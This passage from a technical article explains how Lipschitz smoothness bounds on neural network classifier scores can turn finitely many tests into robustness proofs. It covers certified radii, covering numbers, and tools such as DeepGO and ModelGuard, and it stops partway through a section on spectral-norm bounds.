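# Smoothness of Learned Classifiers and Its Effect on Testing and Adversarial Robustness

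## What smoothness, test coverage and adversarial robustness mean

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a class. It might sort photographs by kind of animal, or use the positions and speeds of two aircraft to choose advice for a pilot. A learned classifier is trained on examples rather than given rules written by a programmer. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple numerical operations whose constants are adjusted during training. For each input, the network computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score.

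A learned classifier is smooth if its scores change slowly as the input changes. Smoothness matters in testing because a test of one input is then evidence about nearby inputs. It matters in security because an attacker who can change an input only slightly can then change the scores only slightly.

### Continuity in engineering and in software

Engineers relied on this idea in testing long before machine learning. An engineer who hangs one, two and three tonnes from a steel beam and measures how far it bends will trust it at two and a half tonnes without another test, because the bending varies continuously with the load. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), limited testing gives compelling evidence about physical products because this continuity lets engineers draw wide inferences from a few sample points. Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty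 of really teaching computing science*, gave the example of people who want to know whether a hammer suits a range of nails, and who try only the smallest and the largest and assume it will work on the sizes in between.

Both inferences use more than continuity. Continuity guarantees that a small enough change in the load has a small effect, but it doesn't determine how small the change must be, and half a tonne might be too much. The engineer also knows roughly how fast the bending can grow as the load increases. The hammer case relies on monotonicity, which means that the output only ever moves in one direction as the input increases, so the results at the two ends bracket everything between them. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) applied monotonicity to software. They combined an analysis of whether a continuous function is monotonic with a defined set of tests to draw conclusions about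 input values they had not tested. Few learned classifiers are monotonic in their inputs, so similar inferences about them usually have to rely on a limit on the rate of change.

Several leading writers on software reliability denied that programs allow inferences of this kind. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) sorted engineering products into analog, discrete and hybrid systems. Continuous functions describe an analog system, so it holds no hidden surprises within its operating range. Engineers can test a discrete system exhaustively if it has few states, and they can handle most hybrids by listing the discrete states and using continuous mathematics inside each one. Parnas argued that software has far too many states for exhaustive testing and lacks the continuity of analog systems. Dijkstra went further, writing that changing a single bit of a program or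 its data can have the most drastic consequences, and that computing has no meaningful metric, and never will have one, in which small changes have small effects.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could demonstrate the reliability that regulators expect of critical systems, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flying hours in an airliner. They argued that nobody can use continuity assumptions to validate software, because digital systems in general implement discontinuous mappings from input to output. They added that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much of some identifiable stress, so a tester can't find the failures by increasing a load, as an engineer can with a beam. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*,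 calculated how much testing this requires. If a passed test gives no information about similar inputs, the tester has to rely on statistics, and needs about 5,000 tests without a failure to claim with 99% confidence that the program fails on no more than one input in a thousand.

In *Continuity in Software Systems* (2002), Hamlet proposed several definitions of continuity for programs, related them to existing ideas in testing, and asked what a tester gains from knowing that a program is continuous. He also pointed out that continuity in a program is worth having only where the task itself is continuous, and that many of the tasks people value software for are not.

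A decade later, *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) showed that many everyday programs are continuous after all. For example, a program that sorts a list of numbers is full of branches, points where it does one thing or another depending on a comparison, and a tiny change in the input can send it down a different branch. Yet if no number in the list changes by more than 1, no entry in the sorted list changes by more than 1 either. Sorting is continuous because the branches give the same result at the point where the program switches between them, just as the two halves of the absolute-value function, x and −x, are equal at zero. The paper uses this observation in a mostly automatic method for proving continuity, which checks each branch separately and then checks that the branches match wherever a small change in the input could flip the condition.

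This refutes the general claim that computing has no suitable metric. The metric for sorting is the largest change in any entry of the list. Flipping the leading bit of a number is a very large change by that metric, so Dijkstra's single bit is not a counterexample. Littlewood and Strigini's more cautious position is easier to defend, because they were writing about whole systems, and Chaudhuri and colleagues concede that complete software systems are rarely continuous. In one of Chaudhuri and colleagues' examples, a route-finding program computes the length of the shortest path through a network of roads. If each of the N road lengths changes by a small amount, the shortest length changes by at most N times that amount. The route itself is not continuous, because when two routes are almost equally long, a change of a metre can switch the answer from one to the other.

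### Scores, decisions and margins

A neural network classifier has the same two-part structure. Its score function F takes an input x and returns one real number for each class, F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on. Its decision function f returns the class with the highest score for x. The scores correspond to the path length and the decision to the route.

The score function is continuous. A typical layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple function to each resulting number, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each step is continuous, so the whole chain is too. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that every feed-forward network made of standard layers also has a finite limit on its rate of change, except networks with attention layers, which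 need separate treatment. These statements describe the mathematical function, but the computer that runs it rounds its numbers. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) uses an arithmetic that keeps track of rounding, because rounding errors can create vulnerabilities in safety-critical networks.

The decision function cannot be continuous unless it gives the same answer everywhere. Suppose a network classifies one photograph as a cat and another as a dog, and the first is gradually blended into the second. Since no class lies halfway between cat and dog, the answer must switch abruptly at some point. Near that point, two inputs can be arbitrarily close together and still get different answers. The decision boundary is the set of all such points. Zhou and colleagues prove that any continuous classifier on a box, such as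 the set of all images with brightness values between 0 and 1, is constant. The argument requires a domain in one piece. If the possible inputs fell into two separate clusters, the decision function could give a different answer on each and still be continuous.

So "smooth classifier" has to refer to the scores, a convention that Brau and colleagues state explicitly. In Parnas's terms, a neural network classifier is a hybrid system, continuous up to its last step, where it picks the class with the highest score.

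The margin, which is the highest score minus the second highest at a given input, connects the continuous part to the discrete step. If a network gives an image the scores 4.1 for cat, 1.3 for dog and 0.2 for horse, the margin is 2.8. The margin is zero at the decision boundary, so a change in the input has to reduce it to zero to change the answer. How far the input has to move depends on how fast the scores can change with it.

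### Lipschitz constants and norms

A function is continuous at x if, for every tolerance on the output, there is some distance from x within which the output stays inside that tolerance. The definition sets no minimum for this distance. If it were a millionth of a pixel's brightness, continuity would be useless to a tester.

The Lipschitz condition, which carries the name of the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, supplies the missing number. A function F satisfies it with constant L if, for all inputs x and x′,

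‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

A function is Lipschitz continuous if, for some constant L, its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant, and it limits how narrow a spike can be. If a function outputs a single number and has a Lipschitz constant of 10, its output needs a distance of at least 0.1 to rise by 1 and at least another 0.1 to fall back, so a spike of height 1 is at least 0.2 wide at its base. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that robustness helps testing in general because a robust program has no isolated peaks where the output differs sharply from nearby outputs, which makes random tests more likely to cover its behaviour. Strictly, this benefit comes from the Lipschitz constant rather than from continuity alone. Their own example of a weakly robust program computes eˣ, which is continuous everywhere but still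 amplifies errors enormously when x is large.

A Lipschitz constant is global if the inequality holds over all inputs and local if it holds over some neighbourhood. For example, the function x² has no global constant because it keeps getting steeper, but its local constant is 2 between −1 and 1, and 20 between −10 and 10. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) uses a Lipschitz constant to determine how finely to sample the straight line between two inputs when looking for decision boundaries along it.

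The double bars in the inequality stand for a norm, the chosen measure of the size of a change. The Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. In an image of 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice, has size 0.01 in the maximum norm and size 1 in the Euclidean norm. Turning one black pixel white has size 1 in both. A score with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the Euclidean norm may have a constant as high as 100 in the maximum norm, because the two norms can differ by a factor of 100 for 10,000 coordinates. A Lipschitz constant therefore means little without a stated norm. Zhou and colleagues describe the choice of an adequate metric as an open problem.

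Mathematicians also call a function "smooth" if it has derivatives of every order, and in optimization the word often means that the slope changes slowly. Both properties differ from having a small Lipschitz constant, as a few functions of one variable show.

| Function | Lipschitz constant | Differentiable everywhere? | Largest second derivative (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x, for x from 0 to 1 | none: infinitely steep at 0 | no | unbounded |
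| tanh(1000x) | 1000 | yes, to every order | about 770,000 |
| 1000x | 1000 | yes, to every order | 0 |
| the absolute value of x | 1 | no: kink at 0 | 0 away from the kink |
| 0.001 · sin(1000x) | 1 | yes, to every order | 1000 |

A function can be infinitely differentiable, which is the textbook sense of smooth, and still change very fast. For example, tanh(1000x) is smooth in this sense, but it climbs from about −0.995 to 0.995 as x goes from −0.003 to 0.003, so a tester who sampled every 0.01 could mistake it for a jump. The absolute value function has a sharp corner but never changes faster than its input. ReLU networks have many such corners, which do no harm by themselves. The second derivative, loosely called curvature, measures how quickly the slope changes, so it doesn't show how steep a function is either. It is zero for the line 1000x and large for the gentle ripple in the last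 row.

The shape of the decision boundary also doesn't show how smooth the scores are. Multiplying every score of a network by ten makes the Lipschitz constant ten times larger but leaves the decision function, and therefore the boundary, unchanged. The margins also grow tenfold, so what matters is the margin relative to the Lipschitz constant. Conversely, a very jagged boundary between two classes can come from very smooth scores. If the score is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, moving the input by one unit changes the score by at most one unit, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 whatever shape the boundary has. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to produce such scores, which they call signed distance classifiers. An input near a deep indentation in a jagged boundary is still only a small distance from it, and the smoothness of the score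 does not increase that distance.

### Adversarial perturbations and robust accuracy

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier err. According to Brau and colleagues, Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could use such changes to evade support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and neural networks, and treated the search for them as a minimization problem. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and called the altered inputs adversarial examples, now the usual term. They also offered a first explanation in terms of smoothness. For each of the network's successive operations, they calculated an upper limit on how much it could amplify a disturbance, and these limits were very large.

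Attackers need little computation to find adversarial perturbations, but small ones rarely arise by chance. A classifier can therefore pass thousands of randomly chosen tests even though almost every one of them lies very close to an input it misclassifies.

A classifier is robust at an input x, for perturbations up to size ε, if it gives the same answer at every input within distance ε of x. Its robust accuracy at ε is the probability that it is both correct and robust at an input drawn from real use. When ε is zero, this is ordinary accuracy. The definition requires correctness as well as robustness because a classifier that answers "cat" to every input is robust everywhere but wrong on most inputs.

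Robust accuracy is hard to measure exactly because it depends on every possible perturbation. Attacks give an upper bound on it, and proofs give a lower bound. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, an attack finds a successful perturbation for 300 of those, and a proof shows that none exists for another 450. Robust accuracy on these images is then between 45% and 60%, because it is unknown whether the remaining 150 can be successfully perturbed. The lower figure is the certified robust accuracy. The certified radius at an input is the distance within which a proof guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same.

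How robust a classifier is and how easily its robustness can be proven are separate properties. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary. This makes proof trivial, but the classifier is still fragile if that distance is tiny.

### Test coverage and test oracles

Test coverage is the share of some defined set of conditions that the tests have exercised. For ordinary programs, the set often consists of pieces of the code. Jackson uses full code coverage to mean that the tests execute every statement at least once, which he says is very difficult in practice. A plain feed-forward network runs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can execute nearly all of the code and reveal almost nothing about the classifier. A useful measure for a network therefore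 needs a different set, and the natural candidate is the set of inputs. A tester can state the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, choose a distance r, and ask what share of that range lies within r of some test. Whether r is a sensible distance depends on how fast the classifier's scores change with the input.

A test also needs a correct answer to compare the output against. The source of that answer is called the test oracle, and it can be a person who looks at the image, a physical measurement, or a slower program that people already trust. Bell, Murphy and Kaiser observe in CrossTalk, a US Air Force software journal, that for some applications it is impossible or impractical to know the correct output for an arbitrary input. People often train a classifier because nobody can write down the rule for the right answer, so a person may have to supply the answer for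 each test. Running fewer tests then reduces labeling as well as computation.

Smoothness cannot replace an oracle, because it extends the classifier's answer from a tested input to its neighbours whether or not that answer is right. As Brau and colleagues stress, a guarantee of this kind establishes only that a prediction is stable. If a classifier is confidently wrong at x, it will also be confidently wrong at nearby inputs.

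### Two arguments from smoothness

"Smooth, therefore fewer tests" runs as follows.

1. Over the whole domain of inputs, the score function has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and the tester knows L.
2. At every test input the classifier gives the answer that the oracle confirms, with a margin of at least m.
3. It follows that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within a distance r of each test input, where r is proportional to m divided by L.
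4. The correct answer does not change within that distance either.
5. Every input in the domain, apart from a strip along the borders between classes, lies within r of some test input.
6. The classifier is therefore right everywhere outside the strip, and the smaller L is, the larger r becomes and the fewer tests the job takes.

The exception in the fifth premise is unavoidable. The margin shrinks to zero at a decision boundary, so covering the inputs right up to it would require smaller and smaller distances between tests, and more and more tests. The fourth premise is about the world, not the network. If a small change to a road sign turns a 30 into an 80, the right answer has changed, and a classifier so smooth that it misses the difference will get at least one of the two signs wrong.

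"Smooth, therefore harder to fool" shares some of this reasoning but compares two classifiers.

1. The attacker can change an input by at most ε, in the norm that defines the Lipschitz constant.
2. To succeed, the attacker has to raise the score of a wrong class to at least that of the right one.
3. A change of size ε moves the scores by at most L times ε, so the smoother classifier has a lower ceiling on the damage.
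4. The smoother classifier gets about as many inputs right as the rougher one, with margins about as large.
5. The smoother classifier therefore has the higher robust accuracy.

The fourth premise is necessary because dividing every score by ten reduces both the Lipschitz constant and the margins to a tenth but leaves the classifier exactly as easy to fool. Even together, the four premises establish only that the smoother classifier has the larger guaranteed radius, which is weaker than the stated conclusion. The third premise compares upper bounds on slope. A global Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may be far from any input the classifier will meet. A network that is very steep in some empty region but nearly flat around real images can therefore withstand larger perturbations than one that is moderately steep throughout.

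## How a smoothness bound turns finitely many tests into a proof

A passed test shows that a classifier gives the right answer at one input. To extend finitely many such results to every input in a domain, a tester has to work out how far around each tested input the result holds, then check that these regions cover the domain. Both steps require a known upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant, which is hard to find for a trained network.

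### The certified radius

With two classes, a single score is enough: s(x) = F₁(x) − F₂(x). The classifier answers class 1 where s is positive and class 2 where it is negative, and the margin is the size of s(x). Suppose that s has Lipschitz constant L and that a test at x gives s(x) = m, with m above zero. For any other input x′,

s(x′) ≥ s(x) − L · ‖x − x′‖ = m − L · ‖x − x′‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as the distance between x and x′ is less than m/L, so the certified radius is r = m/L. If the margin m is 0.5 and L is 5, an input has to move by at least 0.1 before the answer can change.

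With more than two classes, L usually describes the whole list of scores, and the margin can shrink from both ends, because the winning score can fall while a rival rises. How fast this happens depends on the norm. Brau and colleagues give the general result for the p-norms, in which the size of a change is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its coordinates. The Euclidean norm is the case p = 2, and the maximum norm is the limit as p goes to infinity. If the same norm measures changes in the input and changes in the scores, the radius is

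r = m / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The number q is called the conjugate of p. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give a short proof in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Suppose that when the input moves a distance t, the winning score falls by a and some rival score rises by b. The Lipschitz condition limits the p-norm of the pair (a, b) to L · t. Hölder's inequality, a standard result that relates a sum to a p-norm, then limits a + b to 2^(1/q) · L · t. Every rival starts at least m behind, so none can catch up while 2^(1/q) · L · t is below m.

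In the maximum norm, q is 1 and the factor is 2, since the winner can fall by the full L · t while the rival rises by the same amount. In the Euclidean norm, the factor is √2, because the squares of the two changes can sum to at most (L · t)², and the gap closes fastest when the changes are equal in size. For p = 1, the norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so the winner's fall and the rival's rise can total at most L · t, and the factor is 1. If L is 5 in each norm, the cat photograph with a margin of 2.8 has a radius of 0.28 in the maximum norm, about 0.40 in the Euclidean norm and 0.56 for p = 1. A tester who knows a separate Lipschitz constant for the difference between each pair of scores can divide by that constant instead. It is never larger than 2^(1/q) · L, so the resulting radius is at least as large.

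### Counting the tests

Every input within distance r of a test input gets the same answer as that test input. If the balls of radius r around the test inputs cover a domain, the tests determine the answer everywhere in it. The smallest number of tests that can cover the domain this way is its covering number at radius r.

For a worked example, take a two-class classifier and the unit cube in d dimensions, which contains every input whose d coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. In the maximum norm a ball of radius r is itself a cube, with sides of length 2r. Suppose that every test returns the right answer with a margin of 0.5 and that L is 5, so r is 0.1. Along one axis, tests at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover the whole interval, and a grid with these five values on every axis covers the cube. That takes 5^d tests. No cleverer arrangement needs fewer, because each ball fills only a fraction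 0.2^d of the volume. (An input halfway between two neighbouring tests is exactly 0.1 from both, where the scores could tie. A margin a hair above 0.5 rules this out.)

With this margin, the number of tests per axis is L rounded up to a whole number. The last column of the table is for 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit.

| L | Tests per axis | 2 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions | 784 dimensions |
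|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 10^784 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 3,125 | 9,765,625 | about 10^548 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 9 | 243 | 59,049 | about 10^374 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | about 10^236 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving L doubles the radius of each ball, which multiplies its volume by 2^d. Reducing L from 10 to 5 cuts the number of tests by exactly this factor. Reducing L from 5 to 2.5 cuts it by less, because the number of tests along each axis must be a whole number and 2.5 rounds up to 3. In ten dimensions, the number of tests falls by a factor of 165 rather than 1,024. With a finer grid, rounding matters less and the factor is closer to 2^d.

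Halving L divides the number of tests by at most 2^d, which is about 10^236 in 784 dimensions, but the original count also grows exponentially with the dimension. At L = 5 the count has about 0.7 digits per dimension, and halving L removes at most 0.3 digits per dimension. A tester who can run a million tests can cover 8 dimensions at L = 5, 12 at L = 2.5 and 19 at L = 1.25. Greater smoothness therefore lets the same number of tests cover a few more dimensions, which helps for a system that takes a handful of sensor readings but not for one that takes images. In 784 dimensions the required number of tests jumps from 1 to about 10^236, because as soon as one test per axis is too few, every axis needs two.

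The single test in the last row is also of little use, because it would prove that the classifier gives the same answer to every possible image. The tests in every other row would prove the same thing, since a complete cover rules out a decision boundary anywhere in the cube. The example therefore fits a region that should belong to a single class, such as all the slightly altered versions of one photograph.

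Other settings need more tests. With more than two classes, the factor of 2 in the maximum norm cuts the radius to 0.05, so L = 5 needs ten tests per axis instead of five. Euclidean balls are round and fill far less space than maximum-norm balls of the same radius. In ten dimensions, a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1 has a volume of about 2.6 × 10^−10, so covering the unit cube takes at least 3.9 billion of them. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), which extends sampled checks of a controller's stability condition to a whole region, uses a general upper bound of (2D/r)^d balls of radius r for a region with Euclidean diameter D. For the ten-dimensional unit cube with r = 0.1, this bound is about 10^18.

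### Why the balls have to cover everything

One might suspect that the balls are wasteful, and that a better argument could draw the same conclusion from fewer tests. If the tester has only L and the test results, no such argument exists. Suppose the tests x₁, x₂, … gave the right answer with margins m₁, m₂, …, and consider the function

g(x) = max over all tests i of (mᵢ − L · ‖x − xᵢ‖).

On the graph of g, each test result is the tip of a cone that slopes down at rate L, and g equals the height of the highest cone at each input. The maximum of several functions is never steeper than the steepest of them, so g has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. It also matches every test. At xᵢ, that test's cone has height mᵢ, and no other cone is higher there because the real score matches both results and changes no faster than L. But an input outside all the balls is farther than mᵢ/L from every xᵢ,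 so every cone is below zero there and g is negative.

So g gives the wrong answer at every uncovered input, but the tester's data can't rule it out because it satisfies the same bound and passes the same tests as the real score function. If the tester leaves out one of the 9,765,625 tests in the ten-dimensional example, g drops to −0.5 at the missing grid point, and the classifier could be as confident in the wrong answer there as it was in the right answer everywhere else.

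Knowing only that the score comes from a neural network does not rule out g. In the maximum norm, g consists of absolute values and maxima, and a ReLU network can compute both exactly, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) and max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). But a tester who can read the weights may be able to rule g out directly, and one who knows that the score is flatter in some part of the domain can use a smaller local constant, and therefore larger balls, there.

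### The strip along the decision boundary

The margin is zero at the decision boundary, so the margin at x is at most L times the distance from x to the boundary. The certified radius is therefore at most that distance. This means the certified ball around x can touch the boundary but not cross it, and tests near the boundary have small balls.

Usually the balls don't touch the boundary. Suppose the score rises at a rate of 1 with distance from the boundary, but L is 5 because it has to cover the steepest place anywhere. A test at a distance of 0.01 then has a margin of 0.01 and a radius of 0.002, so it covers inputs at distances from 0.008 to 0.012. Tests closer to the boundary have smaller balls, so there is a gap between the boundary and the ball of even the nearest test. By the argument from g, the tests don't determine the answer in that gap.

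The tester can make the strip thinner by running more tests. To halve its width, the tester must cover a new layer half as thick as the last, using balls of half the radius. The volume of the layer falls by a factor of 2 and the volume of each ball by 2^d, so the new layer needs about 2^(d−1) times as many tests as the last. That is a factor of 2 in two dimensions and 512 in ten. The strip can disappear only in special cases, where the score rises at the full rate L and the balls lie flat against the boundary, as cubes do against a boundary perpendicular to one axis. Euclidean balls touch a flat boundary at one point each, so finitely many of them leave a strip even for a perfect signed distance classifier.

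### Placing each test where the margin may be lowest

The tests in a regular grid must be close enough together for the smallest margin that might occur, so many of them are unnecessary wherever the margin is larger. In 1972 Piyavskii and Shubert described a search that avoids this by using g to choose the next test. The tester computes g from the results so far, runs the next test where g is lowest, and then recomputes g. The proof is complete if g becomes positive everywhere, and the tester has found an error if any test returns a wrong answer.

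Suppose the domain is the interval from 0 to 1, L is 5, and tests at the two ends give scores of 2.0 and 1.0. The cones from the two ends meet at 0.6, at a height of −1.0, so an error there is still possible. A third test at 0.6 gives a score of 1.4. The lowest point of g on each side of 0.6 is now 0.2, which is positive, so the three tests prove that the answer is the same throughout the interval.

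Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*, analyse the mirror image of this search, which looks for a maximum under upward-opening cones. They note that in the worst case no algorithm beats it. But the worst case is also where it gains least over a grid. How much it gains elsewhere was an open problem from 1991 until Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, settled it up to a logarithmic factor. To find the lowest score on a domain and prove it correct to within ε, the best possible method needs a number of tests roughly proportional to

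∫ dx / (s(x) − s_min + ε)^d,

where s_min is the lowest score and the integral runs over the whole domain. Inputs with scores far above the minimum contribute almost nothing, and inputs with scores close to it contribute almost everything. A search gains a great deal if the margin is low in one small area. If the score is constant it gains nothing, because the integrand is then 1/ε^d everywhere and the tester needs a full grid of about (L/ε)^d tests. One test is enough to find the minimum of a constant score, and all the rest serve to show that no narrow dip lies between the tests. A classifier that is equally confident across a whole region is therefore the most expensive kind to certify with this method.

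Choosing the next test also takes computation, because it requires finding the lowest point of g. In many dimensions, this is closely related to dividing the space into regions according to the nearest test, and Bouttier and colleagues point out that the computation needed for this division grows exponentially with the dimension. Bachoc and colleagues avoid this with a search that repeatedly splits the domain into smaller cells, so that choosing n tests takes about n log n time. This makes each choice faster but doesn't change the number of tests required.

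Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, applied the search to neural networks in a tool called DeepGO. To handle several dimensions, they nest the searches, so that each test along the first coordinate requires a complete search over the second, and so on down to the last. If a search along one coordinate takes ten tests, a search over eight coordinates can take a hundred million. Ruan and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete in the number of inputs that may change, which means nobody knows a fast general method for solving it.

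DeepGO's advantage is that its running time does not depend directly on the size of the network. On six small networks with two inputs, it took about 5 seconds on average on a laptop. SHERLOCK, an earlier tool that translates the network into a system of constraints, took 36 times as long on a 23-core workstation. Ruan and colleagues also tested seven digit classifiers with up to 19 layers on images of 14 by 14 pixels. In each image they chose 8 of the 196 pixels, let those take any brightness, and kept the rest fixed. For one image of a zero, DeepGO proved that no setting of the 8 pixels could bring the first network's confidence below 74%, so the answer could not change. For an image of a nine, it found a setting that cut another network's confidence in the right answer to 1.8%. None of the seven networks was safe on every image and pixel group. The proofs cover every point in a region,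 but each region has only 8 dimensions. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise concludes that the number of inputs that may change limits the method.

DeepGO's guarantee also depends on a true upper bound for L. To speed up the search, Ruan and colleagues propose estimating it by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring tests so far by a factor slightly above 1. They argue that the estimate is large enough in the limit of infinitely many tests, but a real search stops after finitely many. If the first few tests all return the same score, the estimate is zero and the search ends immediately, whatever the scores between them. Bouttier and colleagues show that without prior knowledge of L, no algorithm can stop by itself and guarantee the accuracy of its result, because a sufficiently tall and narrow spike can fit between its tests. *Model-Agnostic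 Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) extends the approach to networks whose insides the tester cannot see, but it uses the same estimate and has the same weakness.

### Measuring partial coverage

When a tester can't cover the whole domain with balls, they can still report how much of it the balls cover. Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues (2021) do this for a related problem in *ModelGuard*. Given a neural network that models a vehicle and a recording of the real vehicle's behavior, they check whether any setting of the model's unknown parameters, such as the vehicle's starting position, reproduces the recording to within a tolerance ε. If none does, something has happened that the model doesn't allow for, such as damage to a fin.

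ModelGuard tries parameter settings at random. If one reproduces the recording, then a fitting setting exists. If a setting misses by more than ε, the Lipschitz condition rules out a ball of settings around it, whose radius is the excess over ε divided by L. This excess corresponds to the margin. The share of the parameter space inside the balls is the confidence that no setting fits.

Computing this share exactly means accounting for every overlap between balls, which can take K² comparisons for K samples. Carpenter and colleagues instead use a bound that needs only the sizes of the balls. If a setting x has excess e, any setting within e/(2L) of x has an excess of at least e/2, so its ball contains x. This gives a minimum probability that a random sample will cover x, and hence a maximum probability that all K samples miss it. Averaging over the samples gives an estimate of the uncovered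 share, and standard inequalities turn the estimate into a bound that fails with probability at most δ. (In the published formula, the allowance for sampling error makes a denominator exactly zero, but a slightly larger allowance fixes this.) The bound is conservative, since claiming 90% coverage with δ at 5% requires the estimate and the allowance to total less than about half a percent.

Carpenter and colleagues tried the method on three systems: a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car climbs a hill, a simulated underwater vehicle, and a physical model racing car that steers using laser distance measurements.

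| System | Unknown parameters | L | Average coverage reached | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 2 | 3.47 | above 90% | 2.2 microseconds |
| Underwater vehicle | 4 | 64 | above 80% | 4.8 microseconds |
| Model racing car | 3 | 64 | about 60% | 10.6 microseconds |

The racing car has lower coverage than the underwater vehicle despite having fewer unknowns and the same L, probably because its parameter space is larger. If every sample missed by 0.5 more than the tolerance, each ball would be a cube with sides of 1/64, and covering the parameter space with a grid of these cubes would take about 12 million for the racing car but fewer than a thousand for the underwater vehicle. Whether a Lipschitz constant is large or small depends on the size of the domain, and rescaling the inputs changes both.

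Finding a setting that fits took orders of magnitude fewer samples than reaching high confidence that none exists. Carpenter and colleagues judged the second task too slow to run while the vehicle is moving. Coverage of 90% refers to a share of the volume, not a 90% chance of being right. Since g is negative throughout the uncovered tenth, a setting that fits could lie anywhere in it.

### Bounding the error instead of fixing the answer

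A certified radius concerns only the classifier, and whether the stable answer is also correct away from the test is a separate question. If the truth is itself a Lipschitz function, the tests can bound the error directly. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, proves the following certificate. Let the learned function and the true function both have Lipschitz constants of at most L on some region, let them differ by at most ε at every test, and let every point of the region lie within ρ of a test. Then the error anywhere in the region is at most

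ε + 2Lρ.

At the test nearest to a given point, the learned and true functions differ by at most ε. Between that test and the point, the learned function can change by at most Lρ, and the true function can change by at most Lρ in the opposite direction, so at the point they differ by at most ε + 2Lρ. If the tester instead has a Lipschitz constant L for the error itself, the bound is ε + Lρ. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) proves this second bound for the loss of a model that scores the steps of a solution, and shows that uncertainty about the test results adds another term. More precise testing reduces that term, but only closer tests or a smoother function can reduce Lρ.

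Both versions suit a learned function that represents a continuous quantity, such as a distance, a cost or a vehicle's next position. They don't apply directly to the class a classifier picks, because the correct class changes abruptly at the border between classes.

Aguilar Martín applied the certificate to programs, written by language models, that simulate a physical system so that a planner can choose actions. An acceptance test compares the program with the real dynamics on 40 random runs of 80 steps each. One system is a cart on a track with a wall, and the faulty program leaves out the wall. The cart's own Lipschitz constant away from the wall is 1.27, and ε is 0.01.

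Because the runs are random, the sizes of the gaps between tests depend on chance. Aguilar Martín first took one step from each run and divided the region the cart can reach in that step into 8 parts, each equally likely to receive a sample. The probability that 40 samples leave some part empty is at most 8 × (7/8)^40, or about 4%. If no part is empty, every point has a sample within 0.6, and the error is at most 1.53. Using all 80 steps of each run made it possible to use 36 parts, which lowered the bound on the gaps to 0.363 and the bound on the error to 0.93, with at least 95% confidence. An older type of argument, which counts balls instead of parts, gave a weaker error bound of 2.97 from the same test.

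The missing wall causes an error of 4.2, far more than 0.93, yet the faulty program often passes. This does not contradict the certificate, because the wall is outside the region it covers. The true function also has no Lipschitz constant at the wall, where the cart's speed drops instantly to zero. Inside the certified region, the certificate rules out an error of 4.2 for any pair of functions with L up to 5.77, more than four times the cart's own constant. But at most about 2% of the planner's queries fall in that region, because the planner steers the simulated cart toward a large reward behind the missing wall.

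## Measuring how smooth a trained network is

Both arguments from smoothness need an upper bound on L. Designers can build a network with a known bound, but ordinary training puts no limit on L, so the bound has to come from analyzing the trained network. An analyst who has the weights can calculate an upper bound that holds for every input, while a tester who can only run the network can measure slopes between inputs, which give lower bounds on L and estimates of it.

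### Multiplying the layers together

The simplest upper bound uses the fact that a network is a chain of operations. If one operation amplifies a change at most 3 times and the next at most 2 times, together they amplify it at most 6 times. A ReLU never amplifies a change, so only the weight matrices count. In the Euclidean norm, the most that a matrix W can stretch any vector is its spectral norm ‖W‖. For a network with k weight matrices, therefore,

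L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₖ‖.

Analysts usually estimate each spectral norm by power iteration. They repeatedly multiply a random vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, which turns the vector toward the direction that the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early makes it slightly too small, and the product of the estimates is then not strictly an upper bound.

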